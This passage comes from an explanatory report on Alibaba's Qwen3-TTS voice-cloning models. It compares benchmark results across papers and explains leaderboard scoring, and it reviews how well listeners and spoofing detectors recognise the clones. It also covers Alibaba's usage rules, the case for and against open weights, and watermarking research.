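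Zhou and colleagues list 1.22% and 1.23% instead. They also give an error rate of 6.76% on the difficult Chinese texts and similarity scores of 0.770 in Chinese and 0.717 in English. They credit all of these numbers to Alibaba's technical report, which has different error rates and leaves out the other results. The numbers may come from someone's own run of the model, but readers can't tell whose. In another table, Zhou and colleagues mistakenly copied MiniMax's French similarity score, 0.628, for Qwen3-TTS, whose actual score is 0.714.

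Other parts of these papers do contain new tests. Two further studies, the ZONOS3-Mini report and *Iterate to Differentiate* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ran the model themselves. *Iterate to Differentiate* examines how to tell good speech models apart.

| Paper | Seed-TTS scores for Qwen3-TTS | Its own tests of Qwen3-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* | Copied | Long passages |
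| *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* | Copied | Ten languages, difficult text, long passages, noisy clips |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unclear origin | Listening tests |
| Clark and colleagues | None | 35 languages |
| Shen and colleagues | Own run, Chinese only | Repeated cloning, emotion |

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* probably reuses one set of results from the original Qwen3-TTS report. All 12 error rates for cloning from one language into another match that report to the last digit.

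Tests by competitors also need some caution, because the settings can put a rival at a disadvantage. Alibaba measured VoxCPM2's error rate on the multilingual part of CV3-Eval at 6.21% in English and 9.95% in Korean. Zhou and colleagues, who developed VoxCPM2, report 5.00% and 5.69% on the same test. A good result for Qwen3-TTS in a competitor's paper is therefore stronger evidence than a bad one.

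### Supported and unsupported languages

The widest test, by Clark and colleagues, used about 74,000 recordings, with clean readings in 35 languages and everyday speech in 20. The reference clip and the target text came from different recordings of the same speaker. Qwen3-TTS averaged an error rate of 19.8% across all 55 sets, compared with 6.7% for ZONOS3-Mini.

That average says little about Qwen3-TTS in normal use, because most of the languages are ones it does not officially support. The everyday-speech results are easy to split, since ten of the 20 languages are the official ones. This table shows the averages for cloning without a transcript, which for Qwen3-TTS means embedding-only cloning:

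| Model | Error rate, official ten | Error rate, other ten | Similarity, official ten | Similarity, other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B | **2.1%** | 21.3% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-TTS 0.6B | 2.5% | 27.7% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| VoxCPM2 | 3.4% | 7.1% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 2.9% | **6.7%** | **0.77** | **0.77** |

In its official languages, Qwen3-TTS makes the fewest word errors of the three models, even in the smaller size. But its cloned voices are the least similar to the original speaker's.

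The scoring may favour two of the models. Zyphra trained ZONOS3-Mini to score well with the same speech recogniser and similarity network that Zyphra used in this test. The recogniser, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, scored every language except English. If Alibaba also used it for its undisclosed training rewards, Qwen3-TTS had a similar advantage. Clark and colleagues capped each clip's error rate at 100%, so a few clips with very high error rates could not distort an average, as they may have done in the Raon test.

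The model's performance in the other ten languages varies enormously. For some of them, the report also gives the error rate for real recordings:

| Language | Qwen3-TTS 1.7B | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| Hindi | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| Dutch | 10.2% | 6.5% |
| Ukrainian | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Arabic | 13.9% | 11.6% |
| Polish | 51.4% | 9.9% |

Vietnamese, at 48.8%, is nearly as bad as Polish. The Thai and Hindi results suggest that the training data included some speech in these languages, which would fit Alibaba's introduction, where it mentions "more than 10" languages. But a recogniser can correctly transcribe speech with a strong foreign accent, so anyone planning to use the model in Thai or Hindi should ask native speakers to listen first.

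The study also compared Qwen's two cloning modes. Adding the transcript raised similarity on everyday speech from 0.67 to 0.75, but also raised the average error rate from 11.7% to 14.6%. In Chinese, the error rate rose from 2.2% to 5.8%. This supports the earlier advice to use embedding-only cloning for difficult recordings when getting the words right matters most.

### Closer voices and longer texts

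VoxCPM2 shows a similar trade-off on MiniMax's multilingual test. Its clones are more similar to the speaker than those of Qwen3-TTS in all ten official languages except Italian, but it makes more word errors in all except German. In English, its similarity is 0.854 compared with 0.775 for Qwen3-TTS, and its error rate is 2.29% compared with 0.93%.

Zhou and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate about 100 clips on a scale from 1 to 5, without telling them which model had produced each one. This is the kind of listening test that Alibaba's original report lacks:

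| Test | Rating | Qwen3-TTS | VoxCPM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning in Chinese and English | Naturalness | 4.80 | 4.78 |
| Cloning in Chinese and English | Likeness | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| Cloning in eight languages | Naturalness | 4.77 | 4.78 |
| Cloning in eight languages | Likeness | 4.60 | 4.66 |
| Voice design | Naturalness | 4.61 | 4.48 |
| Voice design | Following the description | 4.41 | 4.50 |

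The margins of error are between 0.02 and 0.04. The two models are practically equal at cloning, despite the large gap in their automatic similarity scores. In voice design, Qwen3-TTS sounds more natural but follows the description slightly less well.

Long passages are a clearer weakness. In Fish Audio's test, which used recordings of up to about three minutes, Qwen3-TTS had error rates of 7.69% in English and 8.09% in Chinese, compared with 4.38% and 5.95% for Fish Audio S2. VoxCPM2, a newer open model, also did better than Qwen3-TTS in the later Alibaba test described above, with error rates of 3.20% in English and 0.54% in Chinese, compared with 4.81% and 2.84%.

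Results on these tests depend heavily on the setup. VibeVoice had an English error rate of 28% in Fish Audio's test but 1.78% in Alibaba's original test. Still, two developers using different texts found that Qwen3-TTS no longer leads on long passages.

### Alibaba's successor

Despite its name, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS is not an enlarged Qwen3-TTS. Alibaba built it on CosyVoice 2 and 3, its other line of speech models.

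It supports the ten languages of Qwen3-TTS plus Arabic, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and it covers 20 Chinese dialect regions. It can output audio at 48 kHz, twice the sample rate of Qwen3-TTS, and can produce up to three minutes of speech in one pass.

Users can control a cloned voice by describing the delivery in ordinary language or by inserting tags at particular points in the text. Alibaba added 86 tags for emotions, breathing, coughing and similar effects. For example, "[giggles]" makes the voice laugh softly, according to *阿里甩出“配音”神器* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 智东西. Alibaba sells a Plus version for high-quality recordings and a Flash version for live use, which produces its first audio in about 300 ms.

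Alibaba does not appear to have released the weights. The paper lists the model under "Open-source Models" in several tables but announces no download or licence. 智东西 mentions access only through Alibaba Cloud.

The next table compares the two models. Alibaba copied the Seed-TTS results for Qwen3-TTS and ran the other tests itself:

| Test | Qwen3-TTS 1.7B | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS error rate, Chinese | **0.77%** | 0.84% |
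| Seed-TTS error rate, English | **1.24%** | 1.54% |
| CV3-Eval, average error rate in ten languages | 4.86% | **4.40%** |
| CV3-Eval error rate, difficult Chinese | 11.24% | **7.44%** |
| CV3-Eval error rate, difficult English | **6.53%** | 6.71% |
| Error rate with echoing reference clips | 2.11% | **0.69%** |
| Similarity with noisy reference clips | 0.656 | **0.761** |
| Numbers and symbols read correctly, Chinese | 57.0% | **68.7%** |
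| Numbers and symbols read correctly, English | 60.5% | **65.7%** |

The older model does better on clean, simple sentences in both languages and makes fewer errors in Chinese, English, German and French on CV3-Eval. The newer one is better with poor recordings and most kinds of difficult text. Alibaba trained it on simulated noise, echo and bad phone lines, which probably explains much of that advantage. Alibaba also rewarded high similarity scores during training, so part of the gain in similarity may not be audible.

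The technical report includes no listening test that explicitly compares the new model with Qwen3-TTS. In Alibaba's own instruction test, listeners preferred the new model to an unidentified "previous-generation baseline".

### How a listener ranking works

The best-known evidence for the successor comes from the *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Visitors hear two recordings of the same text, without knowing which models produced them, and choose the one that sounds more natural. The company uses these votes to calculate Elo scores, which were originally developed to rank chess players.

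In the standard version, the expected share of wins for model A against model B depends only on the difference between their scores, *R*:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. After a vote, the score changes by

*K* (*S* − *E*)

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the adjustment. A model that was expected to win 64% of the time gains only 0.36 *K* for winning but drops by 0.64 *K* if it loses. Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one.

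Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus and Speechify's Simba 3.2 are effectively tied. Alibaba's model was first on 16 July 2026 with a score of 1,237. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* gives 1,236 for Alibaba's model and 1,234 for Simba. By the formula, listeners would choose Alibaba's model 50.3% of the time with that gap. In a later snapshot, Simba led by 1,229 to 1,227, with a margin of error of 16 points for each.

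Alibaba had already reached first place in June with another closed model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026). The top five models were then within 24 points of each other, so the fifth would have won nearly 47% of votes against the first.

Qwen3-TTS is not among the five best open models in one 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, which lists Fish Audio S2 Pro (1,117), Step Audio EditX (1,115), Voxtral TTS (1,081), Kokoro (1,066) and Magpie-Multilingual (1,065). If the company ranked Qwen3-TTS at all, the model scored no higher than 1,065. The ranking uses each provider's preset voices, so it doesn't measure cloning.

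### What very low error rates leave out

A speech model with fewer word errors does not always rank higher with listeners. Fish Audio S2 has error rates of 0.54% in Chinese and 0.99% in English on the Seed-TTS test, well below those of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. But its score in the listener ranking is about 110 points lower, which means that listeners would prefer Alibaba's model roughly 65% of the time. The comparison is rough because the ranking scores come from different snapshots and the Seed-TTS test uses cloned voices.

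The differences on the Seed-TTS test are also very small. The successor makes three more errors than Qwen3-TTS per thousand English words, and less than one extra per thousand Chinese characters. Both models have lower error rates than real recordings.

Shen and colleagues studied this problem with 11 open models, including Qwen3-TTS. They cloned voices from the Chinese Seed-TTS recordings and asked trained listeners to rate a sample of the results. The models' error rates differed little, with a standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points. The rank correlation between error rates and listeners' ratings of accuracy was 0.51. With so few models, that could arise by chance about one time in nine. UTMOSv2, a program that predicts naturalness, had a correlation of 0.12 with listeners' ratings of naturalness.

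In a harder version of the test, each model cloned its own output over ten rounds, with each clone serving as the reference clip for the next. If a model skips a word, the next round starts with a transcript that no longer matches the recording, which makes further mistakes more likely. By the tenth round, the standard deviation of the error rates had grown to 17.62 points, and at least two models had error rates above 40%.

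Qwen3-TTS ended with the highest naturalness rating, 3.79, down from 4.27. No other model stayed above 3.2. But its voices no longer resembled the original speakers. Its likeness rating fell from 4.52 to 1.82, and even the best model ended at only 1.98.

Qwen3-TTS also lost much of the emotion. A separate test with happy, sad and angry clips used a program to identify the emotion in each round. Qwen3-TTS averaged 42 out of 100, the second lowest of the 11 models. IndexTTS2 scored 65, and the original recordings scored 80.

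Few users would re-clone a cloned voice ten times, so these results mainly show how stable a model is. They also show differences in naturalness, likeness and emotion that can't be measured by counting correct words. The Seed-TTS test is still useful for identifying models that misread ordinary sentences, but it is no longer a good way to choose between Qwen3-TTS and its strongest rivals.

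## Can listeners or detection software recognise its clones?

People who hear a Qwen3-TTS clone next to a real recording of the same words usually pick out the clone, but Qwen3-TTS fools them more often than the other models in the same test do. Off-the-shelf detection software ranges from useless to moderately good. Detectors appear to work much better when they are trained on speech from the model whose clones they are meant to detect.

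### Real or clone?

In the listening test by Baroudi and colleagues, each round paired a real meeting recording with a clone speaking the same words. Listeners could replay both as often as they liked and then chose the one they thought was real. The fooling rate is the share of rounds in which they chose the clone, so a rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

The researchers also gave the pairs to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table shows fooling rates in percent:

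| System | Listeners, meetings | Gemini, meetings | Gemini, audiobooks | Gemini, emotion | Gemini, radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, embedding-only | **35.6** | 11 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen, in-context | 27.0 | **12** | 14 | **15** | **6** |
| Chatterbox | 9.0 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| XTTS-v2 | 6.0 | 3 | **26** | 3 | 4 |
| F5-TTS | 1.0 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

A fooling rate of 35.6% is closer to guessing than it may look. Suppose a listener recognises a share *d* of the clones with certainty and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses are wrong, so the fooling rate is

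*f* = (1 − *d*) / 2

By this formula, the listeners recognised 29% of Qwen3-TTS's embedding-only clones and 46% of its in-context clones, compared with 82% of Chatterbox's and 98% of F5-TTS's.

The test had only three listeners, all from the same workplace and with little experience of synthetic speech. They judged about 100 pairs per system, which gives each Qwen figure a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Qwen's lead over the other models is much larger than that margin, but the difference between its two modes could easily be due to chance.

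That margin doesn't account for differences between people. Each listener had a separate list of pairs, so one person could shift the average a lot. For example, if the lists were equally long and two listeners had fooling rates of 20%, a third with 67% would raise the average to about 36%. The results are good evidence that Qwen3-TTS was the most convincing of these four models on meeting recordings, but weak evidence of how often it would fool people in general.

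The setting also differs from a real deception. The listeners knew that one of the two clips was fake, and they had the real one for comparison. The meeting transcripts averaged 84 words, or roughly half a minute of speech, which gave listeners plenty of time to notice a flaw. Someone who receives a ten-second voice message has none of these advantages. But a relative or colleague, unlike these listeners, knows how the real person talks.

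### What gave the clones away

Afterwards, all three listeners said they had listened for background sounds, such as other people talking, that only the real recordings contained. All three also noticed that real speakers speed up, slow down and follow the punctuation, while clones usually keep a steady pace. Two noticed that the clones lacked breathing and microphone noise, and two found that clones of emotional speech sounded flatter than the real speech.

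A determined forger can add background and microphone noise to a finished clone with ordinary audio software, so checking for that noise offers little protection. Flaws in pace and emotion are harder to fix by hand, and other tests of Qwen3-TTS found them too.

### Why the AI judge is no substitute

Gemini seems better than people at recognising clones. Qwen's meeting clones fooled it only 11% or 12% of the time. Of the clones that fooled a listener, at most one in six also fooled Gemini, so it can't predict which clones people will believe. It also ranked Chatterbox about level with Qwen3-TTS on the meetings, where listeners found a large difference.

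Its low fooling rates may also be partly due to the order of the clips. Gemini had to pick the synthetic clip, and the published rates cover only rounds where clip A was real and clip B was the clone. If Gemini tends to answer "B" when it can't tell the clips apart, it would get those rounds right without recognising the clone.

Baroudi and colleagues repeated every pair in the opposite order as a check. For XTTS-v2 on audiobooks, Gemini's verdict changed with the order of the clips in 43% of the pairs, the highest share in the study. Averaging the results from both orders would have been a fairer measure.

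### Cloned voices in fake videos

A larger group of people judged Qwen3-TTS voices in fake videos. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) describes a dataset of about 380,000 fake clips made from webcam recordings of 496 consenting people. The clips are in English, German, Italian, French and Spanish. Four voice-cloning models supplied the synthetic speech: Qwen3-TTS, Chatterbox, OmniVoice and a Fish Audio model.

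The researchers asked 51 people to rate 1,036 videos one at a time, on a four-point scale from "real" to "fake". Participants rated 87.6% of the genuine videos as real or probably real. The table shows the same percentage for fakes made with five animation methods, depending on the voice:

| Animation method | Original speech | Qwen3-TTS | Other three voice models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvatarForcing | 43.5 | 60.9 | 38.2–55.2 |
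| KeySync | 63.3 | 53.3 | 25.0–45.5 |
| MuseTalk | 50.0 | 52.0 | 14.3–50.0 |
| LatentSync | 66.7 | 62.5 | 17.4–28.0 |
| PersonaLive | 26.9 | 7.7 | 3.6–11.1 |

Qwen3-TTS was the most convincing of the four voice models with every method except PersonaLive. With AvatarForcing and MuseTalk, fakes using Qwen3-TTS speech passed as real at least as often as fakes that kept the original speech.

Each Qwen figure comes from only 8 to 29 videos, so most have a margin of error of around 20 points or more. The consistent pattern is more informative than any single figure. Participants also judged picture and sound together, and PersonaLive's low scores suggest that a poor picture reveals a fake regardless of the voice. Guessing would not necessarily produce a score of 50% here, as it would for the fooling rate, because participants saw one video at a time.

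### How a spoofing detector works

A spoofing detector is a neural network trained on recordings labelled as genuine or synthetic. It scores each new recording and flags it as synthetic if the score is above a threshold. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) distinguishes two uses. Anti-spoofing protects an automated system, such as a bank's voice login, while deepfake detection warns a human listener. Both can use the same kind of software.

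Voice logins need this protection because the speaker-identity check does not look for signs of synthesis. In the study by Jin and colleagues, a speaker-verification program accepted nearly all Qwen3-TTS clones of ten English speakers as the real person. It accepted 99% even when the clones read scripts from telephone scams.

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold:

detection rate = clones flagged / all clones

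false-alarm rate = genuine recordings flagged / all genuine recordings

A detector that flags every recording catches every clone but is useless, so detection rates and false alarm rates mean little on their own. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more clones but also raises more false alarms. The equal error rate (EER) summarises this trade-off as the error rate at the threshold where the share of clones missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and one that guesses at random has an EER of 50%.

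### An old detector against new clones

Baroudi and colleagues tested AASIST, a small, freely available detector that works directly on the sound wave. It was trained on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and synthetic speech, and examines only about the first four seconds of a recording. The researchers used it as distributed, with its default threshold, as someone without special expertise might.

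The table shows the percentage of recordings that AASIST flagged as synthetic, with 100 pairs behind each result:

| Recording | Genuine | Qwen, in-context | Qwen, embedding-only | XTTS-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 19 | 39 | 6 | 86 |
| Meetings | 17 | 13 | 1 | 89 |
| Emotion | 14 | 10 | 8 | 91 |
| Radio | 99 | 92 | 87 | 91 |

The detector AASIST flagged Qwen clones more often than genuine speech in only one of eight comparisons, the one with in-context clones of audiobook readers, and it still missed 61% of those clones. In the other seven, it flagged genuine speech more often. Its worst result was on embedding-only clones of meeting speakers, where it flagged 1% of the clones and 17% of the real recordings.

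AASIST seems to react to recording quality as well as to signs of synthesis. The genuine speech in its training data was of studio quality, and a clean clone resembles that more closely than a meeting recorded from across the room does. This would also explain why it flagged 99% of genuine air-traffic-control transmissions as synthetic, a result the researchers attribute to the noisy, narrow radio channel.

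They also conclude that no other threshold would make AASIST work on radio. Their published rates don't prove this, because they come from a single threshold. The conclusion is still likely, since AASIST flagged genuine transmissions more often than it flagged any system's clones.

The detector was working, since it caught 86% to 91% of XTTS-v2's clones outside radio. Listeners also found XTTS-v2 easy to recognise, but listeners and detectors don't always agree. F5-TTS fooled listeners in only 1% of rounds, yet AASIST caught just 36% of its meeting clones, with 14% false alarms. Software evidently relies on different traces than people do, so a clone that rarely fools listeners can still get past a detector.

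### Nine detectors on the same clones

AASIST is a weak choice for detecting Qwen3-TTS clones. Jin and colleagues tested it and eight other detectors on 300 genuine recordings of ten English speakers and 300 Qwen3-TTS clones of the same speakers. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Equal error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECAPA | **25.7%** | **74.2%** |
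| WavLM-ECAPA | 26.7% | 73.5% |
| SQ-LLM | 28.7% | 71.5% |
| TCM-ADD | 35.3% | 64.5% |
| Wav2Vec2-ECAPA | 41.3% | 58.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | 41.3% | 58.5% |
| XLSR-SLS | 46.0% | 55.2% |
| RawNet2 | 47.3% | 52.5% |
| AASIST | 49.3% | 50.8% |

The three best detectors all build on large networks pretrained on a great deal of speech. One of them, SQ-LLM, is derived from Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-Omni. But using a pretrained network isn't enough, because Wav2Vec2-ECAPA and XLSR-SLS also do so and did much worse.

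It is also hard to predict which detector will work. In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the detector XLSR-SLS on three other speech models. They concluded that it excels at detecting autoregressive speech, in which a model predicts each code from those before it. Qwen3-TTS generates speech this way, yet XLSR-SLS did little better than guessing on its speech.

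The accuracy column is probably too optimistic. Jin and colleagues say they calculated accuracy at each detector's default threshold where one exists. But for every detector except XLSR-SLS, the accuracy and the EER add up to 100%, to within 0.2 percentage points. With equal numbers of clones and genuine recordings, that happens at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test recordings are clones, and a bank or a journalist wouldn't have that information.

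Length may have made some clones easier to spot. Two hundred of the 300 clones were readings of scam scripts, while the genuine recordings contained only ordinary sentences. In a related test in the same study, Qwen's readings of such scripts averaged 27 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for ordinary sentences. The researchers warn that differences in text and recording conditions may have influenced the scores.

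### Is Qwen3-TTS unusually hard to detect?

Qwen3-TTS's clones were the hardest to detect when measured by median equal error rate (EER) across the nine detectors. Its median was 41.3%, the highest of the 18 speech models in the main comparison. But someone who wants to catch clones would use the best detector. With the best detector for each model, MGM-Omni (29.0%), Spark-TTS (29.3%) and CosyVoice 2 (26.3%) were slightly harder to catch than Qwen3-TTS (25.7%).

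Newer models are not always harder to detect. In the study's appendix, the same nine detectors had a median EER of only 4.3% on clones from Fish Audio S2, the later model with a similar design. The detectors' age therefore can't fully explain their poor results on Qwen3-TTS. Some detail of how each model produces sound must matter too, but the study doesn't identify it.

### What newer training data can do

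All nine detectors are older than Qwen3-TTS, so they could not have been trained on its speech. King calls speech from a previously unseen kind of generator a fundamental problem for detection.

Detectors do better when they are trained on speech more like the speech they have to detect. Singh and colleagues describe earlier work with Codecfake, a dataset containing synthetic speech made, like Qwen's, with neural codecs. Detectors trained on it had an average EER 41.4% lower than detectors trained on older kinds of synthetic speech.

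Segna and colleagues went further and trained detectors on their own dataset, including its Qwen3-TTS voices. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine clip. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows one audio-only detector, (B)RAVEn-A, after training on three different datasets:

| Training data | AUC on all BabelFake test videos | AUC on fakes with Qwen3-TTS voices |
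|---|---|---|
| MAVOS-DD (2025) | 43.9% | 38–44% |
| DeepSpeak | 60.1% | 63–72% |
| BabelFake (2026) | 80.0% | Not reported |

The ranges in the last column cover the five animation methods. The version trained on MAVOS-DD did worse than guessing, so it tended to rate real voices as more likely to be fake than clones.

The 80.0% probably understates how well the retrained detector recognises cloned voices, because many of the fake videos keep the original speech, leaving no cloned voice to detect. The scores of the two older versions imply that roughly 60% to 70% of the fakes have a synthetic voice. If the retrained version was no better than chance on the rest, it would need an AUC above 90% on the synthetic voices to reach 80.0% overall. This is a rough estimate for all four voice models together, and Qwen's voices could be harder to detect than average.

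It is also a limited test of what training can achieve, because the researchers left the large speech network unchanged and trained only a single layer on top of it. Detectors that also used the picture did even better, with an AUC of up to 97.4%, but they can't do this for phone calls, which have only audio.

The retrained detector had an easier task than it would face in practice. The people in the test videos weren't in its training data, but the voices came from the same four models and the same kind of webcam recording. The results don't show whether it would detect clones made by newer speech models, or a Qwen3-TTS clone over a bad phone line.

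Singh and colleagues, who work for UncovAI, report that the company's commercial detector achieved near-perfect detection of speech from three recent models. They did not test Qwen3-TTS.

### What an alarm is worth

King also warns that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. This matters most where clones are rare. If a bank received 10,000 calls, ten of them from cloned voices, and screened them using HuBERT-ECAPA with the error rate from the table above, it would catch about seven clones but also flag roughly 2,560 genuine callers. Only about one alarm in 350 would be correct.

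The bank could raise the threshold to annoy fewer customers, but it would then miss more clones. At this level of accuracy, an alarm can justify a further check, such as calling the customer back on a known number, but it can't show that a voice is fake. Baroudi and colleagues consider disclosing synthetic speech more dependable than detecting it later, but disclosure only works if whoever made the clone cooperates.

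## What safeguards and laws apply to voice cloning with these models?

Alibaba released the Qwen3-TTS weights without documenting any safeguard against misuse. Its cloud customers have to accept rules on consent and impersonation, but people who download the models do not. Several laws now require labels on synthetic speech. They mostly apply to companies that offer a service and people who publish the audio, so they have little effect on an anonymous caller who runs the model on a gaming computer.

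### What Alibaba built in

The technical report has no section on misuse, consent or watermarking (adding an inaudible signal that identifies speech as synthetic). Qwen's Hugging Face page for the 0.6B Base model gives instructions for cloning a voice but no rules on whose voice a user may clone. It doesn't mention a watermark or a tool for detecting one. The models' Apache 2.0 licence doesn't forbid impersonation.

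Alibaba's cloud service has more rules. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen voice cloning API Reference* (2026) describes the hosted version of Qwen3-TTS as of February. Customers need an account key and are responsible for having the rights to the voice. Cloning fails if the speaker in the clip talks about political, pornographic or violent subjects. The filter doesn't check whether the speaker consented, so a stolen recording would pass if it avoided those subjects. Each voice costs one cent, and in the sample code the customer uploads a recording, names the voice and can use it immediately.

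The rules for free trials are stricter. Alibaba Cloud requires users to promise that the recording is of their own voice, and it bans recordings of third parties and minors. Users may not remove "AI-generated" labels or share the results. Alibaba says it deletes the original recording once the clone is ready.

The Qwen Cloud (2026) customer agreement bans paying customers of Alibaba's platform from impersonation and requires them to promise that they have the necessary consents. They must also label output where the law requires it. Alibaba may scan content automatically, suspend accounts and report suspected crimes to the authorities.

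| | Downloaded weights | Alibaba Cloud trial | Qwen Cloud, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose voice | No rule in the licence | Only the user's own | Anyone who has consented |
| Labels | None documented | User must leave them in place | Customer adds them where the law requires |
| Automated checks | None documented | Not specified | Possible |
| Can Alibaba cut off access? | No | Yes | Yes |

The cloud rules rely mainly on promises, but accounts let Alibaba link a voice to a customer and stop that customer from making more recordings. Alibaba can't do either when someone runs the model at home.

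Alibaba's own rules may also matter less for Qwen3-TTS than they did at first. The company's current cloud guide, also titled *Voice Cloning*, lists newer Qwen-Audio models but not Qwen3-TTS. Other companies still host the model. DeepInfra, for example, advertises cloning "any voice" from about three seconds of audio.

### What other developers did

The open model Chatterbox adds a watermark called PerTh to every clip by default. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, describe it as a signal too quiet for people to hear but readable by a trained network. One of them works for Resemble AI, which makes Chatterbox. Anyone who runs the open code can switch the watermark off, as Müller and Debus did for their experiments, so the default mostly marks speech from people who have no reason to hide its origin.

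Some developers have restricted access to voice cloning. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which clones a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but did not release it widely, because of the risk of misuse. In 2025, ByteDance published MegaTTS 3 without the part that encodes new voices. Users had to send ByteDance a recording and wait for it to be checked and processed.

Withdrawing a model after its release works less well. Microsoft published VibeVoice in August 2025 with an audible disclaimer and a watermark, then took the code offline the next month after finding that people had used the model in unintended ways. Copies survived, and Jin and colleagues included VibeVoice among the open models they tested in 2026. Alibaba would face the same problem if it tried to withdraw Qwen3-TTS.

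### The case for open weights

Open weights let people use the model without sending recordings to a company. This matters especially for voices, because people can't change a leaked voice as they would a password. Qwen Cloud says it may process customers' content in other countries, which could rule it out for a hospital or a law firm.

The open weights also let people adapt the model to needs that Alibaba did not plan for. Lane's Irish voice and the narrator for Ronacher's game both depended on them.

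Open weights also help defenders. Researchers can generate thousands of clones to train detectors and can test new watermarks inside the model. A cloud service could allow some of this work, but the company could change the model or close the researchers' accounts at any time.

### The case against, and the evidence on fraud

The main objection is that criminals get the same access. After cloning his own voice from a less than ideal recording, the programmer Ronacher warned that over a poor phone line "it won't be very hard to trick your grandmother". This is his impression rather than a test result, but it is plausible because a phone line hides many of the flaws that listeners noticed in good recordings.

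Losses from voice-cloning scams are hard to measure. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. That figure includes scams by text message, email and callers who used their own voices, so losses from voice cloning can't be separated out. Many victims never report a scam, and those who do may not know whether the voice was synthetic.

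Linking a scam to Qwen3-TTS would be even harder. Without a known watermark, investigators have little in a recording to identify the software that made it. The number of publicly documented cases would therefore be a poor guide to how often people misuse the model.

The case for or against releasing Qwen3-TTS depends on how much it added to the tools criminals already had. Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS were available earlier, so withholding Qwen3-TTS would not have prevented voice cloning. But in the one direct comparison, its clones fooled listeners more often than those models' clones did, so it probably made convincing fraud somewhat easier, though nobody has measured by how much.

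Willison wants everyone to know how available voice cloning has become. Families who know this can agree to hang up and call back on a known number whenever a caller who sounds like a relative asks for money, a precaution that works however good the clone is.

### What a watermark can prove

A watermark is useful evidence when a detector finds it, but its absence says very little. Suppose a share *s* of all clones carry a watermark, a detector finds it in a share *t* of those, and it wrongly reports one in a share *f* of real recordings. Finding a watermark multiplies the odds that a recording is synthetic by

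*s* *t* / *f*

and finding none multiplies them by

(1 − *s* *t*) / (1 − *f*)

If 10% of clones carry a watermark, *t* is 100%, and *f* is 1%, a positive result multiplies the odds that a voice is cloned by 10. A negative result multiplies them by 0.91, which barely changes them. As long as popular models produce unmarked speech, a missing watermark is weak evidence that a voice is real.

A provider that runs Qwen3-TTS as a service could add its own watermark. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the 0.6B model. It hides a 16-bit number in each clip, enough to tell 65,536 customers apart. While the model generates speech, small added networks alter its internal vectors to encode the number, and another network reads it from the finished audio.

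| Processing after generation | Bits read correctly | Marked clips detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| MP3 compression | 99.9% | 100% |
| Added noise | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Harshest test | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right. The detection rates fit a rule that at least 14 of the 16 bits must match, which happens by chance in about 0.2% of unmarked recordings. With *a* as the share of bits read correctly, the rate is

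Σ C(16, *k*) *a*ᵏ (1 − *a*)¹⁶⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 14, 15 and 16

For *a* = 0.762, this gives 23%. It also matches the other published rates closely enough to suggest that the researchers calculated them from the average bit accuracy instead of counting detected clips. If some clips lose many more bits than others, the real rates could differ.

Tracing a clip to a customer is harder than recognising the watermark. With 10,000 possible customers, Liu and colleagues identified the right one 93.2% of the time after ordinary processing, but only 39.4% of the time after processing meant to disrupt the watermark. A program that predicts naturalness also rated the marked speech lower, at 2.8 out of 5, compared with about 3.5 for two variants whose watermarks could not be read.

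Another approach changes how the model picks its audio codes. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, adjust the model's score for each possible code *i* at step *t*:

new score = old score + *δ* *b*ₜ *g*(*i*)

A secret key sets *b*ₜ to +1 or −1 at each step, *g*(*i*) is a fixed value for each code, and *δ* sets the strength. The detector turns the audio back into codes and checks whether their values rise and fall with the key. Some codes change whenever software re-encodes the audio, so the method gives similar values to codes that often replace each other. After eight rounds of re-encoding, the detector found the watermark in 80.7% of clips, compared with 8.3% for an older method. The main test used Mimi, the codec on which Alibaba modelled its tokenizer. The method might therefore suit Qwen3-TTS, but Lee and colleagues did not test it on that model.

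Both methods depend on a provider running the model and giving users only the audio. Someone who runs the open weights can use software without the watermarking step. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, which is harder to avoid, but Alibaba can't add one to the copies people already have.

### When watermarks mislead detectors

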